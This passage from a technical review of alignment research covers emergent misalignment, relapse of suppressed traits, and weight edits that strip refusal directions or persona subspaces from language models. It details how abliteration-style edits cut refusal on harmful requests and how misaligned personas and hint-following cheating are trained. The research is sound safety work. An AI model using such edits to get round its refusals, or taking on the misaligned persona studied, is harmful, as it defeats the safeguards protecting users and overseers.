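| Safe answers, supervised | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Safe answers after bad openings, supervised | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

PEARL was by far the most durable. Supervised training on the same kind of bad openings held up much less well, so the openings alone don't explain PEARL's durability. Part of its lead comes from sampling more answers per prompt. In a separate comparison without the supervised round, sampling as many answers as PEARL cut GRPO's misalignment after 18,000 examples from 3.2% to 1.5%, still well above PEARL's 0.1%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and judged the results, but three other judges also scored PEARL's misalignment at 1.4% or less throughout.

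The first row appears to be the original model, which had never been misaligned, trained on the same insecure code. Its final 26.5% is close to the 29.5% of the model that the researchers had misaligned on purpose. If it is the original model, then none of the corrected models relapsed much faster than a model with no history of misalignment became misaligned, and most relapsed more slowly.

For most corrections this isn't a fair test of relearning, because the safe answers may have made the model safer than it was originally. The correction with secure code comes closest to a fair test. On a 100-point alignment score, that model started at 82 and the original at 83. After 2,000 examples they were at 68 and 64, and after 6,000 they were at 56 and 58, so the corrected model didn't clearly become misaligned faster than the original.

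That is hard to reconcile with rehearsal priming, but the experiments differ. He and colleagues used LoRA and did not stop the correction as soon as behaviour matched the original. Further correction may have removed what Huang and colleagues still found, or built up something that opposes it. The trait could also have come back faster at first, with the difference disappearing by the time the model had seen 2,000 examples. At the least, emergent misalignment that was trained away does not always come back faster.

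### Narrow and broad triggers

PEARL's advantage was smaller for cheating. A misleading hint changed the original gpt-oss-20b's right answer to the suggested wrong one 26% of the time, and training the model to cheat raised this to 70%. PEARL cut the rate to 2%, but 2,000 more examples of cheating brought it back to 22%. Supervised suppression cut it to 6%, and the same retraining raised it to 36%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised suppression held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples. He and colleagues think this is because supervised training can target a known hint directly, whereas PEARL's varied starting points help more when the behaviour can take many forms.

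After supervised suppression and 2,000 examples of retraining, cheating returned to about half its original rate and broad misalignment to a quarter. This difference doesn't establish that broad traits are easier to suppress for good, because the retraining was much more direct for cheating, where it rewarded the same act that the test measured. For the broad behaviour, the model trained on insecure code and then answered questions about boredom or making money, so the trait had to spread from one topic to others. A fair comparison would retrain the broad behaviour on openly malicious answers.

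Training on harmless reasoning data had little effect on the broad behaviour. In the model that had undergone supervised suppression, misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. Cheating in gpt-oss-20b rose after training on the reasoning data, from 6% to 11% where it had been suppressed with supervised training, from 7% to 12% with GRPO and from 2% to 4% with PEARL. It is unclear whether this was a relapse, because all three rates are still far below the original model's 26% and He and colleagues don't report how the same data would have affected that model.

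### Relapse or general drift?

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* includes the missing control, for a similar behaviour. Its four methods train a model to respond the same way with and without a hint, by matching its output text, activations, attention patterns or how often it gives the suggested answer. Both the trained and the original models then went through the 125 steps of harmless training mentioned earlier. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a wrong hint changed a right answer, and the share of each method's improvement that was lost.

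| Model and what the training matched | Before | After | Improvement lost (%) | Lost beyond the original model's rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Gemma, output text | 11.6 | 18.5 | 19 | −8 |
| Gemma, activations | 24.1 | 33.0 | 36 | −4 |
| Gemma, attention | 25.7 | 36.3 | 45 | 3 |
| Gemma, answer rates | 9.1 | 19.9 | 27 | 2 |
| Llama, original | 55.5 | 69.9 | – | – |
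| Llama, output text | 35.0 | 49.2 | 67 | −7 |
| Llama, activations | 23.6 | 43.4 | 62 | 16 |
| Llama, attention | 27.4 | 42.7 | 54 | 3 |
| Llama, answer rates | 4.2 | 19.2 | 29 | 1 |

For Gemma, most of the apparent relapse disappears after subtracting the original model's rise. For Llama, a loss of 16% remains after matching activations. The effect is in the same direction in all three runs, but the uncertainty interval runs from −2% to 35%.

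Subtracting percentage points assumes that harmless training should add the same number of points to every model. Llama trained on answer rates rose by 15 points and the original Llama by 14, which looks like no relapse. But the odds rose more than fivefold for the trained model and less than twofold for the original. Neither scale is obviously right. The subtraction also works less well for kinds of hint that the models had not trained on. On those hints, the Gemma models that matched activations or attention had improved less, and even after the correction they lost 42% and 50% of that improvement, respectively.

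The study also found that a few attention heads carry information from hints to the answer, and that they already do so after pretraining. In the trained models, resetting those heads to their activations without the hint corrected 84–91% of the remaining errors in Gemma and 60–81% in Llama, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The heads behind the behaviour were therefore still in use in Gemma, even though harmless training caused no measurable relapse on the trained hint, so the absence of a relapse is poor evidence that a trait is gone.

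### When a return is evidence of a surviving trait

A trait can come back in a few training steps even if training had removed it completely. Traits that rest on a few directions may lie along a steep direction in the weights, in which case a model learns them quickly both times. Quick relearning suggests that part of the trait remained only if it is faster than the first round of learning from the same starting point.

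The remainder includes different things depending on which model is used for comparison. A second model with the same pretraining already has the attention heads that carry hints, or the ability to recognise harm, so any extra speed must come from the first model's history with the trait. Random weights have none of these abilities, so the advantage over them in Luo and colleagues' networks reflects everything that pretraining had built. Familiar wording can also speed up relearning, so the best evidence would be a faster return on new examples, in topics that the retraining data don't cover, along with an internal measurement of the same remainder.

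None of the four studies measured how many directions its trait occupied. Huang and colleagues leave the connection between their theory and low-dimensional directions to future work. He and colleagues compare narrow and broad triggers, but a trigger's breadth describes when a behaviour appears, which doesn't show how many directions the behaviour depends on. A malicious persona can appear in answers on every topic and still depend mostly on one direction, while a habit tied to a single kind of prompt might involve many. To find out whether concentrated traits return faster, researchers would have to measure how many directions each of several traits occupies, train each trait away, and compare how fast it returns with how fast a model without that training history learns it.

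## If a direction is cut out of the weights, does later training undo the change?

In the experiments on relapse, researchers removed a trait by training against it. They can also edit the weights directly to increase or decrease how much the model writes along the trait's direction. A developer might build good behaviour into an open-weight model this way before release. But users routinely fine-tune the models they download, so the edit is only useful if its effect lasts. Glass and colleagues edited five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to shorten their answers or to weaken their refusals, and then gave each one ordinary further training. Under supervised training, much of the refusal came back, even though the edit to the weights barely changed.

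### An edit for brevity

To find a brevity direction d, the researchers took prompts that invite long answers, such as a request to explain the stock market, and compared the activations with and without an added instruction to be very brief. They then amplified whatever certain weight matrices already wrote along d:

W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

If d is again (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a matrix writes (2, 3, 1) to the residual stream, the reading along d is 2. With a = 0.5, the edit adds half of that reading, 1 × d, so the matrix writes (2.6, 3, 1.8) and the reading rises to 3. A matrix that writes nothing along d is left unchanged, so this edit can't create brevity where there was none. Setting a = 1 everywhere produced degenerate text in early tests, so an automatic search chose a strength for each layer, favoring settings that gave short answers and little change on unrelated prompts.

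Glass and colleagues measured the average length of answers to 300 questions, each with the instruction to be brief. Preservation has the same form as it did for refusal:

P = (L_base − L_after) / (L_base − L_edited)

L is the average answer length in tokens, measured before the edit, straight after it, and after later training. In Qwen3-14B, the edit cut the average from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 26.8. The share of the edit's effect that survived is therefore P = (30.8 − 26.8)/(30.8 − 17.1) = 4/13.7 = 0.29, or 29%. A value above 1 means later training made the answers even shorter, and a negative value means they ended up longer than before the edit.

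The table gives average lengths in tokens, with preservation in brackets.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 (1.00) | 54.6 (0.95) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 (1.18) | 77.4 (1.09) |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 (1.22) | 75.1 (1.02) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 (0.29) | 15.3 (1.13) |
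| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 (−0.03) | 74.5 (0.96) |

Brevity survived reinforcement learning in every model. Under supervised training, it survived completely in the three Llama models and disappeared in SOLAR, so the average preservation of 0.73 doesn't represent any of the five models well. Qwen's low value is partly an artefact of its answers being short to begin with. An increase of about 10 tokens in length removed 71% of the edit's effect in Qwen, but would have removed only 11% in Llama-3.1-8B.

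Training can also shorten the answers of unedited models. Reinforcement learning reduced their average length from 107.8 tokens to 95.9, compared with 59.4 for the edited models, so most of the brevity after that training came from the edit. Glass and colleagues don't report the same control for supervised training. The edited Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B wrote shorter answers after supervised training than before, which suggests that the data favoured short answers in those two models and may explain some of the edit's apparent durability.

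### Refusal returned under supervised training

The second edit reduced the models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. This table gives refusal rates in percent, again with preservation in brackets. The last column is a control in which the original model received the same supervised training without the edit.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Unedited, then supervised training |
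|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 (0.38) | 8 (1.00) | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 (0.47) | 1 (1.00) | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 (0.56) | 3 (1.01) | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 (0.15) | 14 (0.98) | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 (−0.04) | 10 (0.89) | 79 |

On average, supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect and reinforcement learning undid 2%. Supervised training brought the edited SOLAR back to about its original refusal rate of 60%, but it also raised the unedited SOLAR to 79%, leaving the edited copy 17 points lower. If we compare each edited model with its unedited counterpart after the same training, supervised training undid about 62% of the edit's effect on average, instead of 69%.

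The control also shows that this training didn't weaken refusal, whereas Guo and colleagues found that 100 ordinary instructions could. Refusals in the training data may explain the difference. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of their 262,144 supervised examples were refusals, or roughly 260. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 to 50 to restore refusal after harmless fine-tuning. The edited models may therefore have relearned refusal from these examples. Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so it is unclear whether any refusal would have returned without those examples.

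The results suggest that an edit fades to the extent that later training works against it. The supervised data included refusals but little that directly rewarded long answers, which would explain why refusal recovered more than length did. SOLAR doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lost its brevity completely after training on the same data. Qwen and SOLAR, which recovered most, also received a gentler version of the refusal edit than the Llama models did, so the difference in recovery could be due to either the model or the version of the edit.

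The gap between 69% and 2% is weak evidence about how supervised training and reinforcement learning compare in general, and Glass and colleagues warn against using it that way. The two used different datasets, and reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024, at a tenth of the learning rate. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only answers that the model writes. The edited Llama-3.1-8B refused 1% of harmful requests, so it would rarely have produced a refusal to reward. PEARL, designed by He and colleagues, is meant to get around the same difficulty when suppressing bad behaviour.

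Most of these figures come from single runs. When the researchers repeated one condition five times, refusal rates ranged only from 13% to 16%. But that condition was reinforcement learning on Qwen, where refusal had barely changed, and supervised runs might vary more.

### The edit itself barely changed

The obvious explanation for the return of refusal is that training put the old weights back. To check this, Glass and colleagues looked at dᵀW, the list of numbers that determines how strongly each input to a matrix pushes its output along d. Its length is a measure of how strongly the matrix can write along the direction. The vector recovery ratio is the share of the edit's change in that length that later training reversed:

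ρ = (‖dᵀW_after‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

Suppose dᵀW has just two entries, (3, 4), so its length is 5. An edit with a = 0.5 changes it to (4.5, 6), which has a length of 7.5. If later training reduces the length to 7.4, then ρ = (7.4 − 7.5)/(5 − 7.5) = 0.04, so training has reversed 4% of the edit's change in length. A ρ of 1 would mean the length is back to 5.

Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, the average was 0.4% and the highest was below 2%. The figure was 1.0% in the supervised runs that undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect on behaviour.

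A ratio of lengths can miss some changes. Adding (−0.8, 0.6) to the edited (4.5, 6) gives (3.7, 6.6), whose length is still almost 7.6, although the list has clearly changed. Glass and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the edit E the later update U cancels:

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the example, E is (1.5, 2). An update of (−0.15, −0.2) cancels a tenth of it, and (−0.8, 0.6) cancels nothing. In the real models, training cancelled 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%.

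Relative to the original weights, training changed what the matrices wrote along d about 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along random directions. But in the refusal edits to the Llama models, where a direct comparison was possible, the new pattern was nearly at right angles to the old one, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.071. In these runs, ρ stayed low because the new pattern was less than 2% as long as the old one. Glass and colleagues attribute the low ρ to the angle, but that can't be right here, because the edit had left nothing along d and a new pattern at any angle would have raised ρ.

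### How can refusal return if the edit stays?

The edited models had recovered about 1% of what the edit removed, but they refused 61% of harmful requests. They could not have refused so often if refusing still depended on the old weights along d, so something else must now cause the refusals.

In the earlier example with three perpendicular contributions to refusal, cutting out the first direction lowered the total for a harmful request from 6 to 4. If the threshold for refusing is 5 instead of 3, the edited model complies. Later training could bring refusal back without restoring anything along the first direction. It could raise the other two contributions from 2 to 2.6 each, for a total of 5.2, or lower the threshold below 4.

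Older evidence suggests that networks can work around missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model during factual recall increased another layer's effect, which partly compensated without any retraining. This kind of backup can't have been enough to preserve refusal here, since the edited models refused only 6% of harmful requests before further training. But training may have strengthened a backup mechanism that already existed.

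Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained small models after removing the neurons most associated with place names. One of them, DistilBERT, originally scored 0.94 out of 1 at labeling names in text. Removing half of its neurons cut the score to 0.03, and two passes of retraining raised it to 0.92. The concept had partly moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had represented something similar. This retraining taught the lost task directly, so it pushed the model toward recovery much more strongly than training on a few hundred refusals would.

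*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct sign that models can refuse by other routes. Its models, which were trained to give fuller refusals, still refused over 90% of harmful requests after their refusal direction was removed.

Glass and colleagues didn't trace how the models produce refusals after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether training strengthened existing mechanisms or created new ones. They expect the original direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this by steering the models again after fine-tuning.

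The new route could still run partly along the old direction. How far a matrix W pushes activations along d depends on both the length of dᵀW and how well it matches the input. Suppose the old dᵀW had a length of 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the input that a harmful request produces. For an input of length one, it would push by 10. A new dᵀW with a length of 2 and a similarity of 0.8 would push by 1.6, which is 16% of the old push from a vector 2% as long. Fine-tuning tends to produce a dᵀW that matches the input well, because the gradient for a matrix is built from its inputs on the training examples. The weights alone therefore can't show how far activations moved back along d, but measuring those activations on harmful requests after fine-tuning would help.

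*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes the reverse of Glass and colleagues' result, in which refusals returned while the weights behind the original direction stayed almost entirely absent. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, then computed a new refusal direction from the fine-tuned model. Steering along it still made the model refuse harmless requests at a high rate, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. So a model can stop refusing while a direction that triggers refusal still works. Guo and colleagues similarly found a refusal signal that survived harmless training but no longer produced refusals.

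An edit can also fail before any further training, as Nadaf found with three weight edits that left a misaligned persona in place.

### Edited facts fade too

Weight edits that change single facts, such as the city a model names as someone's workplace, can also fade. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested how such edits survive later training in 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Two of the editing methods were MEMIT, which writes many facts into a few layers at once, and AlphaEdit, which restricts the changes to weight directions that should not disturb existing knowledge. The table shows the success rate in percent for 100 edited facts, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions.

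| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99 | 89 | 98 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80 | 58 | 81 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97 | 68 | 18 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93 | 58 | 22 |

Under LoRA, facts edited with AlphaEdit faded more than those edited with MEMIT in all three models. The model also mattered, since full fine-tuning erased most of the edits in Llama 2 and almost none in GPT-J, whichever method had made them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's changes are fragile because they lie along directions that don't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training can overwrite them without raising that loss. That explanation is incomplete, because the loss also doesn't push the weights along those directions.

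Facts learned in pretraining survive later training better than edited facts do. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. The edited GPT-2 XL models recalled about 80% of a set of pretrained facts, and four kinds of fine-tuning left that share nearly unchanged, while recall of edited facts generally fell more. Facts inserted with ROME, a method that edits one layer, were among the quickest to be forgotten under most kinds of training, but they were retained best when the training text had the same format as the edits.

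One reason may be that an edit leaves the old fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single sparse mask on the weights reversed over 70% of unseen edits, while other parts of the model continued to encode the original facts. The paper concludes that these editing methods suppress the retrieval of a fact rather than change what is stored. But the original answer often doesn't return after fine-tuning, as it should if fine-tuning only lifted that suppression. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, as with refusal, the edit's effect faded without returning the model to its earlier state. The original model placed the engraver Laurent Cars's employment in Paris, the edited model placed it in Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the edited model placed it in London.

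Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 with the edited layers frozen, so that training could not change the edits. With 100 edited facts, the share for which the model preferred the new answer to the original still fell from 96% to 72%. With 1,000, the share fell from 100% to 60%. These losses were larger than when every layer could change, perhaps because the remaining layers had to change more.

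Wen and Zhang had more success with freezing. In GPT-2 XL, they edited a fact in one of the first layers and later trained only the layers after the fortieth, out of 48. Edited facts then lasted as well as facts learned in pretraining. This kept the edited layer's input the same, whereas training all the unedited layers can change that input by changing earlier layers.

An edit that removes a direction can therefore stay fully intact in the weights after later training and still lose much of its effect on behaviour. Only retesting the model's behaviour after each round of training can show whether the edit still works.

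## Does it matter whether the direction is removed during training or afterwards?

Glass and colleagues edited finished models, and refusals returned during later training even though the edit stayed in place. Someone who controls the training could instead remove a direction while the model is learning. Nadaf tested both approaches on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a small persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful training prevented the misalignment completely, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

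### A persona subspace that comes before the harmful training

Nadaf extracted the subspace from the original model, before any training on bad data, using the contrast described earlier between a reckless and a careful speaker giving the same answer. Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four topics (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four directions per topic that accounted for most of the differences.

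If the model represents recklessness in the same way on every topic, these four subspaces should overlap. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular directions of length one that span two of them. Then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of topics was 0.51. Two random four-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.0008, so the real ones overlapped about 657 times as much.

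A shared writing style could also produce overlap. Subspaces for style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across topics (0.80), perhaps because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. Nadaf therefore measured how much of the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace, and found that 18% does. So reckless speakers write a little differently, but style doesn't account for most of the persona.

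To test whether the subspace affects behaviour, Nadaf added its main direction to the original model's activations while the model answered general questions. A shift of 15% of the activations' typical length made 0.3% of answers misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at a 20% shift, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%, with nearly all answers still coherent. Adding a random direction at the same strengths produced no misaligned answers.

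So the original model can already behave maliciously, and pushing it along one direction is enough to make it do so. It is unclear whether pretraining or chat training created the subspace, since the model had already been through both.

### Stiff directions

Nadaf also looked for flat directions in the weights, which are directions the weights can move in without changing the model's ordinary predictions. If they exist, training could shift the persona along them, which would help explain why it shifts so readily.

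The weight directions came from three published misaligned models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Nadaf found eight directions along which these models had changed their weights, moved the original model a distance ε along each, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Near the starting point,

change in predictions ≈ c·ε^β

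An ordinary curved direction has β = 2, and a flat one has a higher β. The eight directions had a β of 2.001 and random directions had 2.002, so none was flat.

They were in fact stiff, with 6.9 times the total curvature of eight random directions. The curvature was also concentrated. If eᵢ is the curvature along direction i, the effective number of curved directions is

(Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ²

which is 8 if all eight are equally curved and 1 if a single direction has all the curvature. It was 3.5 for the persona directions and 7.1 for the random ones.

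This resembles the steepness that Springer and colleagues describe, but they measured how sharply safe answers respond to weight changes, whereas Nadaf measured predictions on a fixed set of texts. A direction can strongly affect predictions in general without affecting malice much. Random directions are also a weak baseline, since any direction that fine-tuning uses is likely to affect the model's predictions more than a random one. Nadaf didn't measure the directions used by harmless fine-tuning, so the stiffness may be unrelated to the persona.

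### Removing the subspace while the model learns

In the main experiment, Nadaf used LoRA to fine-tune the model on risky financial advice, projecting the persona subspace out of the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 for every token. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights learned while the subspace was removed. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for this and related experiments. The comparison model in each row was trained the same way but without the intervention.

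| What Nadaf projected the subspace out of | Comparison model | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Activations, throughout twice as much training | 25.3 | 0.02 | – |
| Weight gradients, throughout training | 26.7 | 26.6 | – |
| Activations of an already misaligned model, while it answered | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |

Projecting the subspace out during training removed all the misalignment in three training runs. It also reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero for the advice on extreme sports. Projecting the subspace out at answer time instead removed about 36% of the misalignment, with an uncertainty interval from 17% to 52%. Nadaf suggests the gap may arise because a trained persona also acts through routes outside the subspace, or because projecting at answer time is a weaker operation.

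The random control has a weakness, because a random four-dimensional subspace holds very little of the model's activity, much less than the persona subspace does. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might have disrupted the training. The disruption could have come from removing the direction that represents being an assistant, which overlaps substantially with the persona subspace. But when Nadaf removed that overlap from the persona subspace before projecting the subspace out, misalignment still stayed at zero.

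The intervention also had a large drawback. On finance questions, the ordinary fine-tuned model gave reckless advice 90% of the time, as it had been trained to do, and the model trained with the projection never did. The second model may have failed to learn from the data, and so had nothing to generalise. Or it may have learned to give bad advice in a way that works only while the subspace is missing, which would not show up with the projection off.

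Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment score as the broad misalignment, so anything that makes all answers look more aligned will seem to erase the narrow behaviour too. A separate test of whether the model could still portray a bad character would have helped, but Nadaf didn't run one on this model. The experiment does show that broad misalignment doesn't form while the subspace is missing.

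The loss of the narrow behaviour may not be inevitable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, discouraged misalignment features during training instead of deleting them. They used a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B to find features that both induce misalignment in a good model and reduce it in a bad one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, their penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z₀ is its activity in the original model. The penalty applies only when training strengthens the feature, and the reverse version protects features that fall with misalignment.

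Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, a strong penalty cut misalignment by 93%, while the intended narrow behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, fell by only 4%. So a model can learn to give bad advice on one topic with little broad misalignment. But misalignment returned with longer training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had shifted to other features or layers. Nadaf's projection kept working through a second pass over the data. The two studies used different models, data and layers, so it isn't clear whether deleting the subspace works better than penalising it, or whether Nadaf's model would also have shifted to other features or layers with more training.

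### Why did blocking the weights do nothing?

In the weight-gradient experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of each update that would write along the persona subspace. This had no effect, although it seems as if it should work as well as clearing the activations.

Peng and colleagues' formula for the change in a layer's output, W₀Δh + ΔWh₀, suggests why the filter can miss a shift that a projection removes. The filter removes the persona part of ΔWh₀, which comes from new weights, but leaves W₀Δh, which comes from old weights receiving a changed input. Suppose training makes layer 10 write 1 unit along a harmless-looking direction, and the original weights of layer 12 turn that unit into 3 units along the persona direction. The filter allows the change in layer 10, so the persona reading still rises by 3. A projection at layer 18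 deletes those 3 units wherever they came from.

Projecting the direction out of the activations also removes the training signal for it. If the persona component at layer 18 never reaches later layers, increasing it can't improve the model's answers, so training doesn't push it up there.

Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update that writes along the subspace. The model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, so direct writing can produce some of the trait, though training can also produce the trait without it.

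Blocking weight updates along better-chosen directions did little more to prevent misalignment. In ordinary fine-tuning, 17% of the update's squared size fell along eight output directions taken from the published misaligned models (the hundredfold concentration mentioned earlier). Forbidding updates along these directions reduced that share to below the chance level, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's tendency to write convincing villains and other in-character text, measured by log-probability, fell by almost two thirds. Concentration in the weights was therefore a poor guide to what the misalignment depended on, since training produced nearly as many misaligned answers without these directions.

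### Three edits after training

Nadaf then tried to remove the persona by editing the model's weights after training. All three edits used the activation subspace as if it were also the right set of directions in the weight matrices. Nadaf evaluated them with the log-probability margin described earlier, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to a misaligned answer and an aligned one, and did not have the edited models generate any answers.

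Nadaf tried to remove malice from a model while keeping its ability to portray malice, which it needs to write a villain's dialogue. The method was to take a direction for a misaligned assistant, remove whatever it shared with the directions for quoting a villain, and project the rest out of six matrices in the original model. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats (natural-log units), and the preference for in-character text fell by 0.46. The edit seems to have weakened portrayal more than malice, though the difference is within the margin of error.

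In another edit, Nadaf took the three published misaligned models and subtracted the part of their weight changes that lay along the persona subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the models' preference for misaligned answers by about 30 nats, and the subtraction lowered it by at most 0.15 nats. The small effect is unsurprising, because the subtracted part made up only 0.3% of each weight change.

Nadaf's most informative edit projected the subspace out of six matrices in the original model. To test whether this had removed the persona or only suppressed it, Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations at increasing strengths. If the persona had been removed, it should have taken a greater strength to raise the model's margin by 4 nats, the threshold Nadaf chose for the trait's return. The edited model reached that threshold at the same strength as the unedited model, 15% of the activations'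 typical length, and its margin rose 21% faster as the strength increased. Adding a random direction never raised the margin to the threshold. On average, though, both models still gave the aligned answers higher probability at every strength tested.

Nadaf also repeated the original extraction on the edited model. About 97% of the squared length of the new persona directions lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. The model wasn't trained in between, so it can't have relearned those directions. Other parts of the model were still writing along them.

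These results support Nadaf's conclusion that the edit at most suppressed the persona. But Nadaf edited only six of the model's 96 attention and feedforward matrices that write to the residual stream, so it would have been surprising if the directions had disappeared. Glass and colleagues edited the Llama models far more thoroughly. They completely removed the refusal direction from the matrices they changed, and refusals almost disappeared at first.

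The dose test has a similar limitation. Adding a direction to the activations bypasses the edited matrices, and the edit left most of the later layers that respond to the direction unchanged, so one would expect the dose to change little. The unchanged dose confirms that the edited model can still respond to the persona, but it doesn't measure how quickly harmful training would bring the trait back.

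Nadaf cautions that the three failed edits rely on the same choice of weight directions, so they are closer to one failure than three. Nobody has yet tried editing, after training, the eight directions where the misaligned models' updates concentrate. Nadaf also hasn't tried editing the weight directions that most change the persona reading, which could be found by taking the gradient of d·h with respect to the weights.

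### The training method changes the result

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides a partial check using a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt computed the persona direction from misaligned and aligned answers, not from prompts. When they projected it out of the activations during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. When they projected out a random direction instead, the rate was 4.4%.

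The model mostly kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Writing insecure code may depend less on a reckless persona than giving reckless advice does, which would explain why Nadaf's model lost its narrow behaviour and this one didn't. But the result comes from a single training run.

They also removed the direction afterwards, from a model already misaligned by training on bad medical advice. Projecting it out of a band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%. Projecting it out of every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. So in this model too, late removal was only partly effective unless it was strong enough to do other damage. The early and late experiments used different training data and methods, so the rates don't show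 which timing works better.

Their main finding is that the same data can move a model in opposite directions, depending on the training method. After training on insecure code, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a separate series with different LoRA ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Over the same range, the cosine similarity between the model's overall drift and the persona direction fell from 0.17 to 0.05. With full fine-tuning, the similarity was −0.10.

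Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. A low-rank update has little capacity to learn the specific habit of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a persona that would write such code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit directly. As evidence, they added a little of the persona direction to the original model's activations, and insecure code became easier for it to predict. The same addition made almost no difference in the fully fine-tuned model, as expected if that model no longer relied on the persona.

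The negative sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona almost as far as insecure code did. The movement therefore seems to come from full fine-tuning itself rather than from what the model learned about security. The effect of rank also appeared only at 32 billion parameters. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

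Full fine-tuning isn't generally safe either. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. Wang and colleagues also misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, in work that Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning throughout. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general malice in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but have no way to measure this.

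### Is it the same direction every time?

Removing a direction during training requires knowing which one to remove, and Nadaf's results suggest that a single subspace covers many kinds of bad data. In published models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates. Training on bad financial advice also raised the preference for misaligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats, and training on bad medical advice raised that preference on financial questions by 11 nats.

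The earlier toy model of shared and local causes predicts that spreading the same amount of bad data over more topics should strengthen the shared cause. Nadaf tested this with about 230,000 tokens of bad data. Training on four topics together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding up four separately trained LoRA updates did. But when Nadaf also counted the change in aligned answers, the difference became −9.2. The judged misalignment rates don't resolve the conflict, since they were 27% for four topics, 15% on average for one topic, and 41% for code and finance together. These results are not enough to support Nadaf's conclusion that spreading bad data out makes misalignment worse.

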